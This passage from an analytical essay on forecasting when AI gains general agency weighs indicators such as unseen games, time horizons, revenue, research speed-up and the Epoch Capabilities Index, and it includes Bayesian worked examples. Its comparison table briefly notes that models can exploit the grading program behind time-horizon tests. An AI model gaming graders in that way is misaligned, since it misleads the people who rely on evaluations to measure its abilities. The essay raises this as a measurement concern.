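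Requiring all four conditions makes the date later than it would be for any one alone. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met by some date, and they were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be only 41 percent. The rules also exclude any model trained on ten or more SAT exams, which probably disqualifies most leading models whatever their ability. AI companies also have little reason to test a new model on a 1984 game. The date could therefore move later because nobody has run the right test, even while AI improves quickly.

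People have also published complete maps of the game, so a forecaster interested in agency would learn more from a question about a newly released game.

### Todd's scoring of earlier forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by 24 October. Todd used published forecasts and surveys, including answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

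| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
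| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by this date.

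The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof.

Two mistakes explain much of Todd's error. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, much as Cotra did in January 2026. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but when the faster trend continued, all his forecasts were too slow at once. He also expected scores to rise by a steady number of points. When progress is exponential, a test score that has doubled from 2 to 4 percent may later double from 10 to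 20 percent, adding 10 points instead of 2.

His scoring has several weaknesses. He chose the questions and graded himself, and only five of his forecasts were formal. He counted how many results fell within his stated ranges instead of calculating a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The misses are also not independent, because one period of fast progress could raise the results on all these tests.

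In October, Todd also graded forecasts for the end of 2026. Forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong before their deadline, but those that are too high can't be. For example, the leading companies' revenue had already passed the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion, while his own median of $225 billion could still turn out to be right. An early count therefore finds more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. This makes the overall tally less reliable, though it doesn't undermine the results on mathematics and programming, which were far above the forecasts. Most of the questions also concern narrow tests, so they are weak evidence of whether forecasters underestimated progress in agency.

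### When is it fair to reinterpret a milestone?

After a milestone is met, a forecaster may decide that it means less than she thought. This is justified if she can show that the result was achieved without the ability she wanted to detect. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is a good example, and some of its findings counted against the company's own models while others counted in their favour. If she can only say that the result feels less impressive than she expected, she may be changing the criterion to protect her forecast.

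In the 2023 dialogue, each participant said how much reaching each stage of Kokotajlo's six-stage path to superintelligence would change their forecast. In stage 4, millions of people would treat an AI as a coworker and trust it with their passwords, and researchers at leading companies would be about twice as productive. Erdil said reaching this stage would raise his probability of superintelligence within about two and a half years from 6 to 30 percent.

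More than two years later, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached stage 4, but Erdil did not raise his probability to 30 percent as he had promised. Erdil could not remember how he had originally interpreted the stage, but thought he must have pictured something more impressive. He estimated that AI had progressed about as fast as in his 75th to 80th percentile scenario from 2023, and that raising his probability to 30 percent would require progress at or above the 90th percentile.

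This answer is partly convincing. If he had learned only that progress was among the fastest 20 to 25 percent of the cases he had imagined, the limit on how far an event can raise a probability means that 6 percent could have become at most 24 to 30 percent. Progress near the slow end of that range should raise it less. Erdil had also warned at the time that the stages were too vague to judge, and Kokotajlo conceded that the world might still be in stage 3. But Erdil worked out what stage 4 should mean after seeing the outcome, so nobody can tell whether he would have accepted the same evidence in 2023.

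The two men later found a much clearer test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but needs engineers to run them. He thought AI would probably be able to replace those engineers for most of the experiments within four years, and he understood Erdil to think this would probably take more than 15. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not. Agents did all the engineering in two research projects by Kirgis and colleagues, which suggests that AI was close to passing this test by July 2026, if it had not already.

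Forecasters with short timelines also change their criteria. Kokotajlo, for example, did not base his lower threshold for an Automated Coder on any new measurement. When Lifland and colleagues regraded *AI 2027* in August, they left out some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. Their biggest error was on public interest in AI, where the survey they had used showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Dropping old predictions may be sensible when estimating the current pace, but the forecasters could avoid suspicion by also publishing the score with the original list.

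Erdil may soon face the same question about video games, which he ranked above revenue as evidence in March 2025. According to Patel, by November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam within the next year, yet his median date for full automation was still 2040. These views are consistent if the 2040 date already assumes that AI will beat the games. In that case, success should hardly change his forecast, and failure should make it later. To show that he is not changing the criterion, he could say now which ability he expects AI to still lack once it can beat any game, and what result would convince him that AI had gained it.

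## How should the indicators be weighted together?

Test scores, revenue and the speed of AI research all rose during 2026. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether an agency unlock has occurred, and they rarely are.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an unlock is 10 percent likely (the numbers here are invented). An AI then finishes a newly released game, a result with a likelihood ratio of 8. The best time horizon also becomes much longer, and a model completes most of a set of long office tasks. These last two results each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If she treats all three results as independent, she uses Bayes' rule to multiply her odds by 72, which raises her probability to 89 percent.

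But whatever allowed the AI to finish the game may also have made the other two results likely. Suppose that, once she knows about the game, each of those results is only 1.3 times as likely with an unlock as without one. The combined ratio is then 8 × 1.3 × 1.3, about 13.5, and her credence rises only to 60 percent.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds without an unlock shows how a ratio of 3 can shrink to 1.3. In 200 of them, developers have trained their models intensively on long simulated tasks. This training raises the chance of finishing the game from 2.5 to 40 percent, and the chance of a long time horizon from 17.5 to 80 percent.

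| Worlds without an unlock | Intensive training | No intensive training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI has finished the game | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI has finished the game and has a long horizon | 64 | 3.5 | 67.5 |

A long horizon occurs in 30 percent of all 1,000 worlds, but in 67.5 percent of those where AI has finished the game. If a long horizon is 90 percent likely in worlds with an unlock, its ratio is 3 (90/30) before the forecaster hears about the game and 1.33 (90/67.5) afterwards. If the office tasks follow the same pattern, their ratio is about 1.2, and her final probability of an unlock is 58 percent.

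Failures can share a cause too. A model that misreads small text on a screen may fail both a game and an office task for that reason.

Occasionally, two results together are stronger evidence than multiplying their separate likelihood ratios implies. Suppose a company that hadn't achieved general agency could afford to train a model on imitation games or on imitation office software, but not on both. Success at both would then be very unlikely without general agency.

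### What the indicators have in common

Leading developers rely on similar training methods, especially reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The same few companies also produce most of the best results. If one of them finds a better way to train on long tasks, its next model may improve at games, METR's tasks and OSWorld 2.0 at once. Those three gains would mostly be evidence of one improvement in training.

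Computing power also links test scores to sales. More computing power makes models better, and better models earn more. Todd pointed out in the spring that higher revenue pays for more computing power.

The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd found that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Similarly, if one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. A forecaster should therefore not count the faster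 growth in total revenue as confirmation that AI progress has accelerated.

The tests can also share a weakness. Naam argues that researchers favour clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them, and so leave out much of the messiness of real work. If models are bad at messy work, many benchmarks will fail to show it for the same reason.

Epoch AI found that the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was about 0.7 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures rest on few observations, and Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate closely over several years and still disagree about which current model is better. The correlations are a good reason not to multiply benchmark results together as if they were independent, but a forecaster can't work out from them how much to discount each result.

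### How the AI Futures Model combines three indicators

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, then forecasts when the leading company will have that much. The project explained in August 2026 that the estimated requirement can come from any of three indicators, or "anchors": time horizon, revenue or coding uplift.

To use the time-horizon anchor, a forecaster chooses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimates how much effective compute would produce it. It is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far horizon growth will exceed an exponential trend.

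For the revenue anchor, the forecaster instead chooses a level of revenue and extends the past pattern, in which revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow, so they assume five- to sevenfold growth a year instead of tenfold, which means a tenfold increase would take 18 to 21 points. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

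The authors give the most weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists and d is the doubling time, the wait is:

wait = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

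| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, from Anthropic's April survey | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, his approximate lower bound | 44 months | April 2030 |

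The table shows that the authors prefer uplift because the forecast date depends less on the threshold chosen. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. Raising the required time horizon from a working month to three years would add more than five doublings, or about 21 months at four months each.

But the present uplift is hard to measure, and going from one end of its range (1.04 to 4) to the other moves the date by more than two and a half years. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

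They argue that exaggeration by staff would not affect the growth rate much unless it had been getting worse. This is fair if the surveys are comparable, but the earlier figure is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code. The later one is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can raise more easily than they can a median.

In the full model, the doubling time falls as AI takes over more of the coding, and AI research speeds up the growth of effective compute. The model also infers the required uplift from how coding automation progresses, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose it.

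Each author assigns weights to the anchors, and the model averages the resulting forecasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that three anchors give probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 percent for an Automated Coder by some date. With weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter, the average is 52.5 percent. An average can't exceed the highest individual forecast, so methods that share the same evidence can't make the forecast more extreme by agreeing. If the methods were independent, averaging would be too cautious.

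All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Only a small increase in confidence is reasonable, because the anchors share evidence about software and use the same forecast of effective compute. If an Automated Coder is 30 index points away, for example, a slowdown from 15 to 10 points a year would lengthen the wait from two years to three, whichever anchor set the requirement. The authors also chose the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results while doing so, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before choosing his uplift estimates.

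The authors' forecasts differed from one another more than the anchors did. After they adjusted for what the model leaves out, their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Halstead, for example, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, partly to allow for unknown errors.

In November, Lifland and colleagues dealt with the dependence between indicators more directly. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up they had inferred from METR's report. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast became slower, because the speed-up had risen more steeply in most of the futures they had kept. Someone multiplying separate ratios might have counted the May speed-up as further evidence for an early date. The simulation avoids this error only if its assumptions about how the indicators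 are related are roughly right.

### What a single score can hide

Some researchers instead merge many results into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection. It relies on item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains, education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The basic formula is:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

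C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to task lengths. Epoch AI estimates these values together, so a model gets a higher index score for doing well on tests where other strong models score poorly.

The index can track progress over many years, even after the best models have mastered the older tests. But a forecaster looking for one missing ability needs more than a single number. Suppose a job requires vision, memory and planning, and failures in each are independent. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time at each will complete the job 34 percent of the time. A model with success rates of 95, 95 and 20 percent has the same average but will complete the job only 18 percent of the time.

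Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its capabilities index for fields such as mathematics and software. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 155 overall but does as well at mathematics as a typical model that scores 160. The separate versions help with comparing models, but they can't show that one field is improving faster than AI as a whole, because Epoch AI adjusts them to the same scale as the general index.

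Some evidence suggests that agency varies separately from general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a large pattern in which some models do better on almost everything, and a smaller, borderline significant one in which some models do well at agentic tasks but badly at vision and perhaps mathematics. A single score can't represent both patterns. The index's correlation with individual benchmarks also ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, and at 0.46 it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a benchmark's scores (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

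According to Epoch AI, a model needs only four benchmark results to receive an index score, so it could receive one without taking any test of agency. Developers can also train a model for particular benchmarks, which would inflate its score.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration uses Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, hugobowne's page of notes on the institute, this version includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

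### Comparing the indicators

In the table, exposure to training is how easily developers could train a model on the test or something similar. Lead time is the probable time between a change in the indicator and the later automation of most remote work. Ease of gaming is how easily a company or a model could improve the result without improving the ability being measured. The ratings are judgements based on how each indicator works.

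| Indicator | Specific to agency | Exposure to training | Lead time | Measurement error | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly released commercial games | High: players must learn the rules and change plans | Low: no guides exist, though similar games do | Long: no customers need to adopt anything | Low with many games, high with one | Low if an independent panel chooses the games |
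| ARC-AGI-3 | Medium: the rules are new, but the games are short | High: developers can generate similar games | Long: no customers need to adopt anything | Medium: the harness can greatly change the score | Medium: the test games are secret, but the format is public |
| Long tasks in unfamiliar software | High: success requires memory, vision and action together | Medium: new programs often resemble old ones | Medium: the tasks are close to paid work | Medium: graders can reject correct work | Medium: models can use code to avoid the screen |
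| Time horizons | Medium: tasks are long, but instructions are clear | High: software is easy to train on | Long: evaluators can test a model before its release | High at the longest lengths: few tasks are long enough | High: models can exploit the grading program |
| Paid-project tests | Medium: failure may come from a missing specialist skill | Medium: developers can collect similar projects | Short: acceptable work is nearly ready to sell | Medium: people have to judge quality | Low: people inspect the finished work |
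| Revenue | Low: customers also buy narrow tools | Low: customers choose the tasks | Short: customers must adopt the product first | Low in audited accounts, high in run rates | Medium: companies choose their prices and definitions |
| Research speed-up | Low: people still direct most of the work | High: laboratories mostly do familiar software work | Long: faster research comes before its results | High: the answer depends on the comparison | Medium: the company controls much of the evidence |

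Whether AI will master games long before full automation is a matter of opinion. Erdil's forecasts imply a gap of more than a decade between AI beating any Steam game and full automation, while someone who expects agency to be the last missing capability would expect a much shorter gap.

A forecaster learns most from indicators with different weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 scores and time horizons can both rise because developers have trained on similar tasks, so strong results on both don't rule out that explanation. A newly released game and revenue from accountants make a better pair, because neither training on games that imitate the test nor building good accounting software would improve both.

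### The right weight depends on the question

The same result can be strong evidence for one hypothesis and weak evidence for another. If OpenAI earned $500 billion in a year, that would be excellent evidence that its products are economically useful, but much weaker evidence that AI had gained general agency, because most of the sales might come from programming tools. If an AI finished many unseen games, that would be strong evidence that it can adapt to new settings, but weak evidence that companies could use it cheaply and reliably enough to replace workers.

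Research speed-up mainly affects how soon AI will gain the abilities it lacks. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automated research be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

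How much this changes a forecast depends on whether the acceleration continues. If the pace of progress doubles once and then stays constant, a ten-year wait for general agency falls to five years, provided all the necessary work can speed up. If the pace starts at twice the old rate and then doubles every year, the wait falls to a little over two years.

A good test of research taste would help forecasters choose between these cases, because AI that chooses experiments well could speed up research with less human direction. The AI Futures Project was not tracking research taste as an indicator in August, but by November it was extrapolating research taste as one way to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher. Halstead noted in August that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. Models did badly when METR asked them to design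 new evaluations, but that work has no answer key, so both results may be right.

### When the indicators disagree

Suppose AI companies earn very high revenue but their models fail on unseen games. The table uses invented probabilities similar to those in earlier examples. High revenue is 50 percent likely with an agency unlock and 20 percent likely without one. Success on an unseen game is 80 percent likely with an unlock and 10 percent likely without one. Multiplying the probabilities is easier to defend for this pair because training for games does little to increase sales, though revenue and game performance both still depend on computing power.

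| Observation | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| High revenue, failure on the game | 2.5 × 0.22 = 0.56 | 6% |
| High revenue, failure that poor vision might explain | 2.5 × 0.56 = 1.39 | 13% |
| Success on the game, low revenue years later | 8 × 0.63 = 5 | 36% |
| Success on the game, low revenue a few months later | 8 × 0.97 = 7.8 | 46% |
| High revenue, no game test | 2.5 | 22% |

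In the first row, the failure outweighs the revenue, and the forecaster's credence in an unlock falls. She could still expect AI to take over a great deal of programming, since we would expect both the revenue and the failure from very useful software tools without general agency. She should look at which occupations the revenue comes from and rerun the games with text descriptions. In the second row, we assume that poor vision would make a model with general agency fail half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Failure is then much weaker evidence, and her credence rises slightly.

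In the reverse pattern, a model finishes unseen games but AI companies earn little. The model may be too expensive or unreliable for paid work, or it may have learned a general skill at games that does not carry over to office work. Competition could also have pushed prices down. The best next test would be long tasks in newly written office software, which would show whether the ability extends beyond games without waiting for customers to adopt the model.

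A few months after the model's success, low revenue is almost as likely with an unlock (95 percent in the example) as without one (98 percent), because companies need time to buy and use the product. Low revenue after several years would be better evidence that something is missing.

### Tests that nobody has run

The evidence in late 2026 may seem to show high revenue and failure on unseen games, but nobody has published a serious test of the strongest models on such games. In the example, a forecaster who counts the missing test as a failure would have a credence of 6 percent, compared with 22 percent if she leaves it out.

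She can lower her credence slightly because companies would probably have announced successes, and none has been published. If there is a 90 percent chance of seeing no published result with an unlock and a 97 percent chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.93, which lowers her credence from 22 to about 21 percent.

Readers can mistake a composite score for a measure of every capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, estimates a model's capability from the tests it has taken, so reading the score this way assumes that the model would do about equally well on the missing ones. A forecaster should mark the missing tests as "not tested" beside the score.

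Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from discussing some important evidence. METR described what kinds of evidence these were and noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are not evidence that Anthropic's research is slower or faster than METR estimated. But outsiders have METR's conclusion without most of the data behind it, so they should count the report as one judgement by informed investigators, and add no further weight for the benchmarks, surveys and interviews that METR already used to reach it.
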